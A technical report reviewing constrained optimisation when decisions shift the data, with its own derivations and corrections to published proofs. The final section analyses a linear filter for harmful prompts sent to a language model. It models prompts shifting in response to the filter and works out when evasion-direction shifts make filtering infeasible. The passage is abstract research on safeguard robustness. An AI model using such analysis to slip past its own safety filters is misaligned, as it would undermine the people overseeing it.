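Relative average regret is the average regret so far divided by the regret of the first round. Yan and Cao's algorithm also comes close to the version that is given A, so having to learn the response adds little regret over a million rounds.

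A simplified regression shows why the shift term matters much more at sensitivity 10. Suppose one feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is x + mθ plus noise of variance 1. The model predicts θx and has no intercept, so it can't predict the shift mθ that it causes. The biased method converges to θ = 1 for every m, because the shift is uncorrelated with x and drops out of the ordinary gradient. The optimal θ is 1/(1 + m²), which fits the effect of x less accurately but shifts the outcome less. In the simulation, m² averages 0.1 per regression at sensitivity 1 and 10 at sensitivity 10. With these values, the biased method's risk is 0.55 at sensitivity 1, where the optimum is 0.545, and 5.5 at sensitivity 10, where the optimum is 0.95 (own calculation).

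The regression is a weak test of the constraints because Yan and Cao set the limit for each connected pair just above the distance between the two regressions' unconstrained optima. The unconstrained optimum therefore satisfies every constraint, so the algorithm could do well with all its multipliers at zero.

The portfolio example has real limits, and it shows the algorithm working in a case its theory doesn't cover, because the loss is linear in the returns and so has no curvature in the data. But Yan and Cao report violations only for the decisions θₜ, not for the perturbed ones. The perturbation to each asset's weight has a standard deviation of 1, while the weight must stay between 0 and 0.3. A perturbed weight stays in that range at most 12 percent of the time, and the chance that all ten do is below one in a billion (own calculation), so almost every deployment of a perturbed decision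 breaks the investor's limits.

### When the constraint reacts too

The estimate of A can also supply the gradient of an induced constraint. The extension in the rest of this section is this report's own derivation. In a location family, the expected constraint value is

G(θ) = E[g(θ; Z₀ + Aθ)],

and its gradient, including the pathwise shift term, is

∇G(θ) = E[∇_θg + Aᵀ∇_zg].

In the city, where ∇_θg = (−1, −1) and ∇_zg = 1, this gives (−0.5, −1).

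The algorithm needs no additional deployments. With the current sample Zₜ, the updates become

θₜ₊₁ = Π[θₜ − η(∇_θℓ + λₜ∇_θg + Âᵀ(∇_zℓ + λₜ∇_zg))]

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + ηg(θₜ; Zₜ)).

The estimate Â should be the one from before round t. Otherwise the same random error would enter both Â and the gradients it multiplies, and their product would be biased.

We could also compute the constraint from the stored samples, shifted by Âθₜ, as Yan and Cao do. That gives a steadier value, but an error in Â then affects the constraint itself. The table shows where each version settles in the city if the estimated effect of road on traffic stays at a given value. The true effect is 0.5.

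| Estimated effect | Decision, constraint measured live | Cost | Decision, constraint from stored samples | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.444 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | (0.519, 0.741) | 0.409 | (0.470, 0.671) | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.400 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 |
| 0.7 | (0.261, 0.870) | 0.412 | (0.275, 0.917) | None, 0.055 to spare |

With live measurements, the city has no shortage in any row and a wrong estimate only raises the cost, whereas an underestimate with stored samples leaves the city permanently short. Live measurement therefore also keeps the constraint satisfied when the response isn't a straight line, as long as the method converges.

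In Lauand and Dall'Anese's power grid example, an estimate of A would let the algorithm include the effect of the power constraints on prices, which the ordinary gradient leaves out. To obtain this estimate, the operator would have to vary the price incentives at random.

Convergence to the optimal point also requires G to be convex. G is convex if g is jointly convex in the decision and the data, because the data move linearly with the decision. The city's constraint is linear, so it meets this condition. Convexity in the decision and the data separately isn't enough. For example, a constraint might limit the product θZ, where θ is the subsidy per trip and Z is the number of trips. If Z averages 1 + aθ, the expected product is θ + aθ², which is convex when a is positive, meaning the subsidy attracts trips, and concave when a is negative.

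The convexity theorem in *Outside the Echo Chamber* applies to constraints as well as losses. If g is convex in the data, has curvature γ_g in the decision θ, and has a gradient in θ that changes by at most β_g per unit change in the data, then G is convex whenever ε ≤ γ_g/(2β_g). Curvature in the performative risk can offset a slightly nonconvex constraint only while the multiplier λ is small, because the Lagrangian multiplies the constraint's negative curvature by λ. The lender's default limit is harder to handle, since it multiplies an approval probability by an outcome and usually isn't convex even when applicants don't react.

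### Noise in the multiplier

The multiplier changes by an exactly known amount each round when the constraint is fixed, but by η times a single noisy measurement when the constraint is induced, and each error stays in λ until later rounds correct it. For small steps, once the city's method has learned A, λ varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.95σ√η, where σ is the standard deviation of traffic. If σ = 1 and η = 0.01, that is about 0.095. Dividing the step size by 100 reduces it to about 0.0095, but the multiplier then takes 100 times as long to build up, and the city is short of capacity in the meantime.

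Noise also keeps the average multiplier above zero for constraints that don't bind. Suppose 4.5 percent of the lender's approved applicants default, below the 5 percent limit. Each default raises the multiplier λ by 0.95η, and each repaid loan lowers it by 0.05η. Because runs of defaults push λ up but it can't fall below zero, λ averages about 4.3η instead of zero.

*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for data that don't react to decisions. Updating λ only when the measured constraint is positive doesn't fix it, because λ then can't come down after the violation has ended. For the lender, this would be worse than the original noise. Every default would raise λ and no repayment would lower it, so λ would grow without limit even though the lender met its target.

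Liu and colleagues instead compute a temporary multiplier, p = max(0, λ + ρĝ), where ĝ is the current measurement and ρ is a positive constant. They use p in the decision step and then move the stored λ only part of the way towards it. While p is positive, this changes λ exactly as an ordinary update with a smaller step size would. But a violation now affects the decision immediately, before λ has built up. So does noise, which is one reason they filter the measurements. In their experiments on resource allocation and fair ranking, among other tasks, the method kept multipliers steadier and came closer to satisfying the constraints than standard primal-dual updates.

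Noisy constraints alone don't rule out √T bounds. In *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, Yu, Neely and Wei (2017) study problems where each round reveals one random sample of the constraints, only after the decision. They prove that under Slater's condition, expected regret and cumulative violation both grow no faster than √T. Their algorithm doesn't need a bound on the multipliers in advance.

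Their samples, however, come from a distribution that the decisions can't change. In the extended algorithm, the gradient also contains the error λ(Â − A)ᵀ∇_zg, which grows with the multiplier λ. The squared error of Â falls as 1/t, so if λ and ∇_zg stay bounded, the squared gradient errors sum to order ln T, well below √T. But λ now depends on noisy measurements, and a proof would have to show that λ stays bounded while Â is still inaccurate.

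## Worst-case bounds on regret and violation

Yan and Cao derive their √T bounds on regret and cumulative violation from biased gradient estimates. The proof shows how much bias a primal-dual method can tolerate. It also has a gap, which an additional assumption closes.

### The proof in steps

Take one fixed constraint g(θ) ≤ 0 and the penalised Lagrangian

L(θ, λ) = PR(θ) + λg(θ) − ½δηλ².

Let eₜ be the error in the estimated gradient of the performative risk in round t, and let S = ΣE‖eₜ‖² be the total expected squared error. The risk is γ-strongly convex, and the constraint is convex. The version below differs from Yan and Cao's in using strong convexity and in its final bound on the violation.

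The proof starts from the *Lagrangian gap*, L(θₜ, λ) − L(θ_PO, λₜ), which compares the algorithm's decision with the optimal point, and its multiplier with an arbitrary fixed λ ≥ 0. A large gap means that the next step brings θₜ closer to θ_PO or λₜ closer to λ. Since these distances start out finite, the gaps can't add up to much. Summing over T rounds with step size η = 1/√T gives

Reg(T) + λVio(T) − ½c√T λ² ≤ B√T + S/√T + X − ½γQ.

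Here c = 1 + δ, Q = ΣE‖θₜ − θ_PO‖², and X is a cross term defined below. The constant B is 2R² + C² + 2L², where R bounds the length of a decision, C the size of the constraint value, and L the gradient of the risk. The penalty cancels the part of the squared gradients that grows with λₜ² if δ is at least about 4L_g², where L_g bounds the gradient of the constraint. The proof also works for larger δ, up to about T/2, but the violation bound grows with δ, so the smallest allowed value is best.

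The cross term is

X = ΣE⟨θ_PO − θₜ, eₜ⟩.

If the estimates were unbiased, each eₜ would average to zero given the past, and X would vanish. Biased estimates can push the decision away from the optimal point in every round. In that case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives only X ≤ 2R√(TS), and this bound is of order T^(3/4) even if S is as small as √T.

Strong convexity gives a better bound. For any vectors a and b, ⟨a, b⟩ ≤ ½γ‖a‖² + ‖b‖²/(2γ), so X ≤ ½γQ + S/(2γ), and the two terms in Q cancel. The further the error pulls the decision from θ_PO, the harder the curvature pulls it back. This leaves

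Reg(T) + λVio(T) − ½c√T λ² ≤ W, where W = B√T + (1/(2γ) + 1/√T)S.

Setting λ = 0 gives the regret bound, Reg(T) ≤ W.

For the violation, we choose the λ that makes the left side largest. If Vio(T) is positive, this is λ = Vio(T)/(c√T), and the inequality becomes

Reg(T) + Vio(T)²/(2c√T) ≤ W.

This bounds the violation only if regret can't be too negative. Suppose a finite optimal multiplier λ* exists. Then θ_PO minimises PR + λ*g, so Reg(T) ≥ −λ*Vio(T): violating the constraint saves at most λ* per unit. Solving the resulting quadratic gives

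Vio(T) ≤ 2cλ*√T + √(2c√T·W).

### The gap in the published proof

Yan and Cao start with only ordinary convexity and bring in strong convexity later, by claiming that ½γ‖θₜ − θ_PO‖² is at most PR(θₜ) − PR(θ_PO). This inequality holds when θₜ satisfies the constraint, but the algorithm's decisions may violate the constraint. In the earlier example with risk ½(θ − 2)² and limit θ ≤ 1, the decision θ = 1.5 has a risk 0.375 below that of the best allowed decision, so the right side is negative and the inequality fails. Keeping the curvature term from the start, as above, avoids the problem.

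They then drop the regret from the final inequality because they assume it is nonnegative, but it can be negative. The repair above needs a finite optimal multiplier. Slater's condition would guarantee one, but they don't assume it.

Without a finite multiplier, the √T bound on violation can fail. Suppose the risk is ½(θ + 1)² for θ between −1 and 1, and the constraint is θ² ≤ 0. Only θ = 0 satisfies the constraint, and no finite multiplier keeps the decision there. Even with exact gradients, the multiplier grows only as T^(1/6), and the violation grows as T^(2/3). With T = 10⁸ and the smallest permitted δ, the violation is about 850,000, above the published bound of 306,000 (own calculation).

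In general, regret can't fall below a negative multiple of T, so the inequality still gives a violation bound of order T^(3/4). *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues proved the same rate in 2012 for online learning with fixed constraints and arbitrarily changing losses.

Negative regret also causes problems in other settings. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) gives an example in which a learner accumulates negative regret in the first two thirds of the rounds, and can then violate the constraint heavily in the last third while its total regret stays at or below zero. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies planning in an unknown environment and isolates the violation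 with a bound on the optimal multiplier, as the repair above does.

A different multiplier update could remove the need for Slater's condition. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, subtract an adaptive amount from each update, which keeps the multiplier from growing too large even when no decision has slack. For data that don't react, they prove expected regret of order √T and violation of order √T log T. Their result allows any sequence of convex losses, including the linear losses defined by biased gradients. If the gradient estimates stay bounded, their algorithm would keep the violation of a fixed constraint at order √T log T however large the bias, with regret of order √T + S (own derivation).

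### How much bias the bounds tolerate

For the primal-dual method with a finite optimal multiplier, both bounds depend on the gradient estimates only through S. The table gives their order.

| Gradient estimate | Total squared error S | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T initial samples | √T | √T | √T |
| T^(1/4) initial samples | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | T^(5/8) |
| Constant bias | T | T | T^(3/4) |

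For a million rounds, the second row reduces the initial sample from 1,000 to 32. Ignoring constants, average regret per round rises from 0.001 to 0.032, and average violation rises from 0.001 to 0.006. The violation rises less because S appears under a square root in its bound.

In the last row, the average violation goes to zero even though the gradient never improves. The multiplier step uses the exact value of the constraint, so it corrects violations regardless of the error in the decision step.

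An induced constraint weakens this protection because its gradient also has an error, hₜ. The total error in the decision step is then eₜ + λₜhₜ, and S gains terms of the form λₜ²‖hₜ‖². If the bias is constant, the total error grows with the multiplier. For example, in the city where each unit of road attracts two units of traffic, the biased method leaves the city one unit short in every round, so the violation grows in proportion to T.

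The bounds can stay at √T if the algorithm learns the response. Suppose the squared error ‖hₜ‖² is at most K/t in round t. After some multiple of √T rounds, the error is small enough for the penalty on the multiplier to cancel its effect. In the earlier rounds, the error is larger, but the multiplier starts at zero and rises by at most C/√T per round, so it is at most a constant and these early errors add only a constant to W (own derivation).

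The argument requires a convex expected constraint, bounded measurements and a finite optimal multiplier. The error bound must also hold in every run, not just on average, because the multiplier and the error may be correlated. With high-probability bounds on the error, this should add only logarithmic factors.

### Initial samples and the logarithmic term

For their own algorithm, Yan and Cao bound S by 2σ²T/n plus a multiple of (ln T)/n, where n is the number of initial samples and σ² bounds the variance of the gradient. The first term comes from sampling noise and the second from the error in Â, the estimate of how decisions change the data.

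The factor 1/n on the second term is a mistake. It comes from assuming that the errors in the n shifted samples are independent and average out, but all the samples use the same Â. For example, if the loss rises by 1 per unit of the data, the gradient error due to Â equals the error in Â for any n. The correct order is T/n + ln T, which Yan and Cao also use when they discuss the result.

The correction doesn't change the main theorem. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, but the constant in front of ln T grows as the exploration noise shrinks, which matters once the perturbed deployments are counted.

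The proof of the sampling term has a smaller flaw. It treats θₜ as independent of the initial samples, although the algorithm computes θₜ from them. A bound that holds for all decisions at once would fix this, but would typically add a factor that depends on the number of decision parameters.

### Counting every deployment

Yan and Cao define regret and violation over the decisions θₜ. Their algorithm also deploys θₜ + uₜ in every round to learn how the data respond, but neither sum includes these deployments. In *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue that regret should cover everyone subject to an imperfect model while the algorithm learns. When their algorithm deploys two models in one step, they count both.

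Yan and Cao's regret grows linearly in T if we count the perturbed deployments. Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance s² in each of d decision parameters. Strong convexity then makes the expected risk of a perturbed decision at least ½γds² higher than that of θₜ. The theorem assumes noise of fixed size, so the excess risk adds up to at least ½γds²T (own derivation). In the city example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the expected cost of each perturbed deployment by 0.01, or 2.5 percent of the optimal cost.

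Perturbation can cause larger violations when the constraint is curved. In Yan and Cao's portfolio simulation, the limit on the variance of returns is 0.01, and the perturbation alone adds 0.1 to the expected variance. Over a million perturbed deployments, the cumulative violation would be at least 90,000 (own calculation).

Shrinking the noise over time restores the √T rate. If the noise has variance t^(−q) in round t, with q between 0 and 1, the perturbed deployments add regret of order T^(1−q). Less noise also slows learning. The squared error of Â falls as t^(q−1), so the gradient errors add up to order T^q. The two terms balance at q = ½, where both are of order √T (own derivation). With this choice, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03 by the millionth round. The step size of the estimator has to fall as 1/√t instead of 1/t, or Â stops moving before it reaches A.

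Suppose the planner instead fixes a constant variance s² in advance. The perturbations then contribute about Ts² to the bound, and the learning error contributes about (ln T)/s². The misplaced factor 1/n would divide the learning error by n = √T, making a variance of about T^(−3/4) appear best, with a total exploration bound of only about T^(1/4). The correct bound at that variance is about T^(3/4).

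Jagadeesan and colleagues avoid separate perturbations by choosing decisions that are informative as well as promising. For location families, they prove regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, counting every deployment and without assuming that the risk is convex. If they assume only that the response has bounded sensitivity, the exponent rises to (d + 1)/(d + 2), where d now measures how many substantially different decisions are close to optimal, so regret is nearly linear for d = 10. Their problem has no constraints of the form g(θ) ≤ 0.

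### Slack that hides violation

Cumulative violation lets slack in one round offset excess in another. A stricter measure adds up only the violations:

Vio₊(T) = Σₜ max(0, g(θₜ)).

Yu, Lee and Lee call this sum the *hard constraint violation*. If the city alternates between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 1.0) units of road and rail, it is 0.2 units short in odd rounds and has 0.2 to spare in even ones. After 1,000 rounds, Vio₊ is 100, while the cumulative violation is zero.

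Yan and Cao prove nothing about Vio₊, but strong convexity gives a bound. With a finite optimal multiplier, ½γQ is at most Reg(T) + λ*Vio(T), so if both are of order √T, then Q is too. The violation in a round is at most L_g times the distance from θₜ to θ_PO, because θ_PO satisfies the constraint. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

E[Vio₊(T)] ≤ L_g√(TQ),

which is of order T^(3/4) (own derivation). If exploration noise has a variance of 1/√t, the perturbed deployments add violations of the same order.

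Bounds of √T on regret and cumulative violation can't imply a better bound on Vio₊. Suppose the city stays near (0.4, 0.8), but rail is alternately too high and too low by 0.2t^(−1/4) in round t. After a million rounds, regret is about 40 and cumulative violation is at most 0.2, but Vio₊ is about 4,200 (own calculation).

Yan and Cao's theorem bounds the average of Vio(T) over all possible runs. This also allows slack in one run to cancel excess in another, but a lender has only one run. For data that don't change in response to decisions, Yu, Lee and Lee also prove bounds that hold with high probability in a single run.

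### Constraints chosen by an adversary

Many papers study constraints that change over time for reasons outside the learner's control. In *constrained online convex optimisation*, the learner makes each decision before seeing that round's loss and constraint. The strongest results hold even when an adversary chooses both.

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation when the learner is compared with the best fixed decision that satisfies the constraint on average over all rounds. An example constructed here shows why. A learner picks x between 0 and 1 in each round. In the first half of the rounds, it earns x and its constraint value is x, so any positive x is a violation. In the second half, it earns nothing, and the constraint value is either −x throughout or x throughout.

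If the constraint function in the second half is −x, the best fixed decision is x = 1. It earns T/2, and its first-half violations cancel in the second half. If the function is x, only x = 0 satisfies the constraint. The learner must choose its first-half decisions without knowing which case it is in. If those decisions average m, it risks regret of (1 − m)T/2 in the first case and a violation of at least mT/2 in the second.

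Castiglioni and colleagues keep the benchmark but guarantee only a fraction of its reward. Let ρ be the margin by which some decision, possibly randomised, satisfies the constraints in every round. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1, their algorithm earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward, minus a term of order √T, and keeps violation at order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ρ = 0.2, the fraction is one sixth. In the example above, ρ is zero, so the guarantee is empty. If the constraints instead come from a fixed distribution, the same algorithm achieves ordinary regret of order √T.

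Most other work uses a weaker benchmark, comparing the learner only with decisions that satisfy the constraint in every round. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), Sinha and Vaze achieved √T regret and, up to logarithmic factors, √T violation in this setting in 2024. In *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) study learners who use shared forecasts to choose from a finite set of actions. Each learner discards an action as soon as it violates a constraint, so the number of violations is at most the number of actions, and regret is still about √T.

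Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, analyse an algorithm that takes a gradient step and then projects onto the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint seen so far. For decisions with two parameters, they prove that regret is of order √T and that the stricter violation measure, Vio₊, is of order T^(1/3), and they conjecture that Vio₊ stays bounded.

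There may be no single decision that satisfies the constraints in every round. In a second paper, *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025), Bechavod and colleagues therefore compare the learner with a sequence of actions that can change over time, where each action only has to satisfy its own round's constraints.

### A benchmark for shifts that the learner causes

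A learner whose decisions change its data could treat the resulting constraints as if an adversary had chosen them, and this can work for bounding the violation. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds the violation over T rounds by order √(Tv) + Tv when the constraint changes by at most v per round. With steps of order 1/√T and a bounded multiplier, the learner's decisions shift the constraint by order 1/√T per round, so the violation would be of order √T if the paper's other conditions hold (own derivation).

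Adversarial regret makes the wrong comparison because it evaluates every alternative on the constraints the learner actually faced, while a different decision would have produced different constraints. At the city's stable point, the recorded requirement is 1.33 units of capacity in every round. The cheapest fixed decision that meets it is (2/3, 2/3), which the city has already built, so the city's adversarial regret is zero, but its performative regret is 0.044 per round.

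The optimal point (0.4, 0.8) breaks the recorded constraint because its 1.2 units fall short of the recorded 1.33. An algorithm that permanently discards decisions that break a recorded constraint would therefore rule out the optimal point after one round at the stable point.

The learner can also weaken its own benchmark. If the city builds two units of road in one round, it attracts one unit of extra traffic, and the recorded requirement rises to 2. The cheapest decision that meets every recorded requirement is then (1, 1), at a cost of 1. A city that builds (1, 1) from then on has no further adversarial regret, although it pays two and a half times the optimal cost.

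Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) propose *policy regret* in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* for environments that react to the learner. It compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have incurred had it followed an alternative from the start and the environment had reacted to that alternative. Performative regret does the same for a population that follows a distribution map (own observation). The benchmark θ_PO is evaluated on the data it would induce and must satisfy the constraint on those data.

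The impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues doesn't apply when the distribution map is fixed, because the expected constraint is then the same function of the decision in every round. A decision that violates it in one round would violate it in any other. The problem is still difficult because the learner observes the constraint only on data from decisions it has deployed.

Regret bounds also depend on how long past decisions affect the environment. Arora and colleagues prove that when learners see only the loss of the action they chose, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adaptive adversary with unbounded memory, but such a guarantee is possible when the memory is bounded. A distribution map has no memory. Drivers who take a year to adjust to a parking price are an intermediate case, since the influence of past prices fades but never quite ends.

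## Safety constraints stated as probabilities

Many safety constraints limit how often something goes wrong rather than the average of some quantity. Suppose the city must have enough capacity on at least 95 percent of days, and extra traffic is normally distributed with mean 0.5x₁ and standard deviation 0.1. Extra traffic is at most 0.5x₁ + 0.164 on 95 percent of days, so the chance constraint becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.164 + 0.5x₁. A planner who knew the distribution could treat this like any earlier constraint. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies a planner who knows neither the distribution nor how it responds to decisions, and can only draw samples from the current deployment.

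They minimise a known cost f(x) subject to

P(g(x; Z) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − p, with Z drawn from D(x),

where p is the permitted violation. The self-consistent solution they look for, which they call a performative solution, is a stable point, not the optimal point. In the city it is (0.776, 0.776), at a cost of 0.603, while the optimal point (0.466, 0.932) costs 0.542 (own calculation).

### Samples in place of a probability

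The *scenario method* draws N samples and requires the new decision to satisfy the constraint on every one of them. If the cost and the constraint are convex in the d decision variables and the solution is unique, its violation is at most p with probability at least 1 − q whenever

Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ q,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For two decision variables, 5 percent permitted violation and 99 percent confidence, this reads

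0.95^N + 0.05N × 0.95^(N−1) ≤ 0.01.

The left side is 0.0104 at N = 129 and 0.00997 at N = 130, so the planner needs 130 samples.

The bound, which holds for any distribution, comes from Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. A decision fixed in advance that fails on more than 5 percent of days would pass 130 samples less than 0.13 percent of the time. But the planner picks the decision after seeing the samples, which makes passing easier. This advantage is limited because at most d samples determine the solution of a convex problem. Removing any other sample leaves the solution unchanged, so the remaining samples act as a test. Adding up the failure probabilities over every possible set of d samples gives an older bound, which requires 301 samples here (own calculation). Campi and Garatti got the sharper bound by working out the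 exact distribution of the violation when exactly d samples determine the solution. Zhu and Han state a correct formula, but their short proof uses the adding-up argument, which yields only the older bound.

In the city, only the sample with the most traffic matters, so 90 samples would be enough. With 130, the average probability of violating the constraint is 1/131, or 0.8 percent, well below the permitted 5 percent. The largest of 130 normal draws lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the city typically keeps a margin of 0.26 when it needs only 0.164.

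### What happens to the guarantee after deployment

The samples come from the distribution that the previous decision induced, and the guarantee holds only there. Zhu and Han assume that deploying x′ instead of x changes the probability that any given decision meets the constraint by at most L_P‖x − x′‖. A scenario solution with violation at most p on the old data therefore has, on its own data,

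violation ≤ p + L_P‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ (own derivation).

In the city, L_P is about 2, so 0.01 units of extra road could add two percentage points to the violation probability. For the first deployment after the old data, the bound exceeds 100 percent, and the true violation probability isn't much lower. The table leaves out sampling error because the planner uses the exact 95 percent level of the previous round's traffic (own calculation).

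| Round | Road and rail, each | Share of days short | With a margin: road and rail, each | Share of days short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 90% | 0.901 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.728 | 18% | 0.832 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.764 | 7.2% | 0.801 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.773 | 5.5% | 0.787 | 3.5% |

The margin in the last two columns is 0.5‖x − xₜ‖, the most that traffic can rise when the decision moves from xₜ to x. The planner adds this margin to the requirement before choosing x. This keeps the city within its limit in every round, but the first round costs 0.81, about a third more than the stable point.

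Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use such a margin for a car that plans a path near a pedestrian who reacts to the car. In each episode they measure how far the pedestrian strays from a predicted path, and set a radius that should contain 90 percent of the actual paths. In their simulation, a radius without the margin contained almost none of the actual paths in the early episodes, and coverage recovered only once the car's plan stopped changing. With the margin, coverage stayed at the target throughout. The method requires a bound on the pedestrian's reaction and a first radius that is already safe. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate without a margin, as Zhu and Han do, and aim for the guarantee to hold at the fixed point.

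Unlike the sensitivity ε, the constant L_P depends on how much traffic varies. In the city example, ε stays at 0.5, but L_P rises from 2 to 20 if the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, because a small shift then moves many more days across the limit. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) shows more generally that if a quantity has density at most m, a Wasserstein shift of w changes the probability that it stays below any threshold by at most √(2mw). For small shifts, this bound is much larger than a linear one.

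A planner can also prepare for the shift by enforcing the constraint on a ball of radius R around each sample, as in Pantazis and Chong's (2026) *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*. If the data move by at most w in Wasserstein distance, at most a share w/R of them can move farther than R. The violation after deployment is then at most the violation certified for the balls plus ε‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖/R (own derivation). The planner needs to know only ε about the shift, but a larger R worsens the decision's objective value.

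### When a self-consistent solution exists

Let Φ(x) be the set of decisions that minimize the objective while meeting the limit on the data x produces. Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to argue that some x belongs to Φ(x). The theorem requires each Φ(x) to be nonempty, closed and convex, and Φ to have a closed graph. The paper shows that Φ(x) is nonempty and compact but not that it is convex, and without convexity such an x may not exist.

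Suppose a city places an emergency depot at a point y between −1 (west) and 1 (east), at cost y². On 4 percent of days an incident in the east requires y ≥ 0.5 + x/4, and on another 4 percent an incident in the west requires y ≤ −0.5 + x/4, where x is the depot's current position. The city may violate these requirements on at most 5 percent of days, so the depot can fail to meet one of them but not both. If the depot is in the east, the western limit is closer to the centre, so the city moves the depot west, which makes the eastern limit the closer one. As the city keeps re-solving the problem, the depot ends up alternating between 0.4 and −0.4 forever. No position is self-consistent, and at x = 0 the best responses are −0.5 and 0.5. If the two limits vary slightly at random, the example is essentially unchanged and satisfies every condition in the existence theorem (own example).

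Zhu and Han's later Assumption 6 supplies the missing convexity by requiring a single lowest-cost decision φ(x) for every x, since a set with one point is convex. The depot fails this assumption at x = 0. Convex feasible sets and a strongly convex cost would guarantee a single minimiser, but the set of decisions that satisfy a constraint 95 percent of the time may not be convex, even if the constraint is convex for each sample.

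If φ also moves at most K times as far as x, with K < 1, the same contraction argument as for repeated minimisation shows that the self-consistent solution exists and is unique, without needing Kakutani's theorem. Zhu and Han try to derive a finite K from their other assumptions. Their proof bounds the change in cost by a multiple of ‖x − x′‖, but combining this with strong convexity bounds only the square of the change in φ, which is too weak for a contraction. K < 1 must therefore be assumed separately.

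### The iteration and its sample schedule

In round t, the planner deploys xₜ, draws Nₜ samples from D(xₜ), and takes the scenario solution as xₜ₊₁. Zhu and Han treat each step as the exact best response φ(xₜ) plus an error. Their proof that the iteration converges to the self-consistent solution with probability one requires a high-probability bound on the error that shrinks to zero. The probabilities of exceeding this bound must also have a finite sum, so that only finitely many rounds exceed it.

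A constant 1 percent risk per round fails the second demand, because about one round in a hundred would go wrong no matter how long the process runs. The risk must therefore shrink from round to round, which requires more samples. Since the risk falls exponentially with the number of samples, Nₜ only has to grow slowly, in proportion to d + ln t. For the feasibility guarantee in two variables, keeping the risk in round t at 0.01/t² requires 130 samples in the first round, 326 in the hundredth and 514 in the ten-thousandth. The risks over all rounds then add up to at most about 1.6 percent (own calculation).

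The first demand is doubtful. Zhu and Han assume that the scenario solution approaches the exact chance-constrained one as N grows, but Pérez-Aros (2019) proves in *Ergodic Approach to Robust Optimization and Infinite Programming Problems* that scenario solutions approach the decision that satisfies the constraint with probability one. This makes sense because each additional sample adds a condition that the decision must meet, and the method makes no use of the permitted 5 percent chance of violation.

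The difference can be large. Suppose traffic is at its mean on 97 percent of days, and an event adds half a unit on the other 3 percent. The chance constraint lets the city ignore events, so the self-consistent solution is (2/3, 2/3), with a loss of 0.444. But 130 samples include at least one event day 98 percent of the time, and the scenario method's solution must then satisfy the constraint on event days too. The iteration settles near (1, 1), with a loss of 1, and more samples make this outcome more likely (own calculation). The result is safe, but it isn't the solution in the convergence theorem.

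Even where the assumption holds, convergence is slow. Zhu and Han give the error as order √(d/N). Since N is proportional to ln t, halving the error requires raising the number of rounds t to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10¹².

Allowing the solution to violate the constraint on some samples would bring the method closer to the chance constraint. Pantazis and Chong give each sample a slack variable with a penalty, so the solution can leave out samples whose constraints would worsen the objective too much. They then bound the probability of violation using the number of samples whose constraints the solution violates or only just satisfies. With a suitable penalty, the city would leave out the event days.

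### A filter whose data move the wrong way

Zhu and Han apply the method to a linear filter for harmful prompts sent to a language model. The filter is a vector w, and each prompt is a numerical vector ξ that represents its text, with label y = 1 if it is benign and −1 if it is harmful. The constraint y⟨w, ξ⟩ ≥ 1 means that the filter classifies the prompt correctly with a margin, and it must hold with probability at least 1 − p. The objective is to minimize ½‖w‖², which selects the shortest w that meets this requirement.

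The data respond to the filter by shifting from ξ₀ to ξ₀ + yα(‖w‖)w, where α measures the strength of the response. For a filter of length r = ‖w‖, the classification margin becomes

y⟨w, ξ₀⟩ + α(r)r².

The second term is never negative, so the shift moves every prompt further onto its correct side. This makes harmful prompts easier to detect, although Zhu and Han describe the shift as evasion. With a constant α, a filter in the model can succeed even on data that carry no information about harm, because the shift separates the two classes when w is long enough.

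With the sign reversed, the margin is y⟨w, ξ₀⟩ − α(r)r². Let m be the largest margin that a filter of length one can achieve on a share 1 − p of the original data. A feasible filter then exists exactly when some permitted length r satisfies

m ≥ 1/r + α(r)r (own derivation).

The last term is the distance the data move. A longer filter needs less clearance (1/r) but causes a larger shift. If α is constant, the right side is smallest at r = 1/√α, where it equals 2√α, so the condition is α ≤ m²/4. The table gives the shortest feasible length for m = 1 (own calculation).

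| Response α | Shift as in the paper | Shift reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
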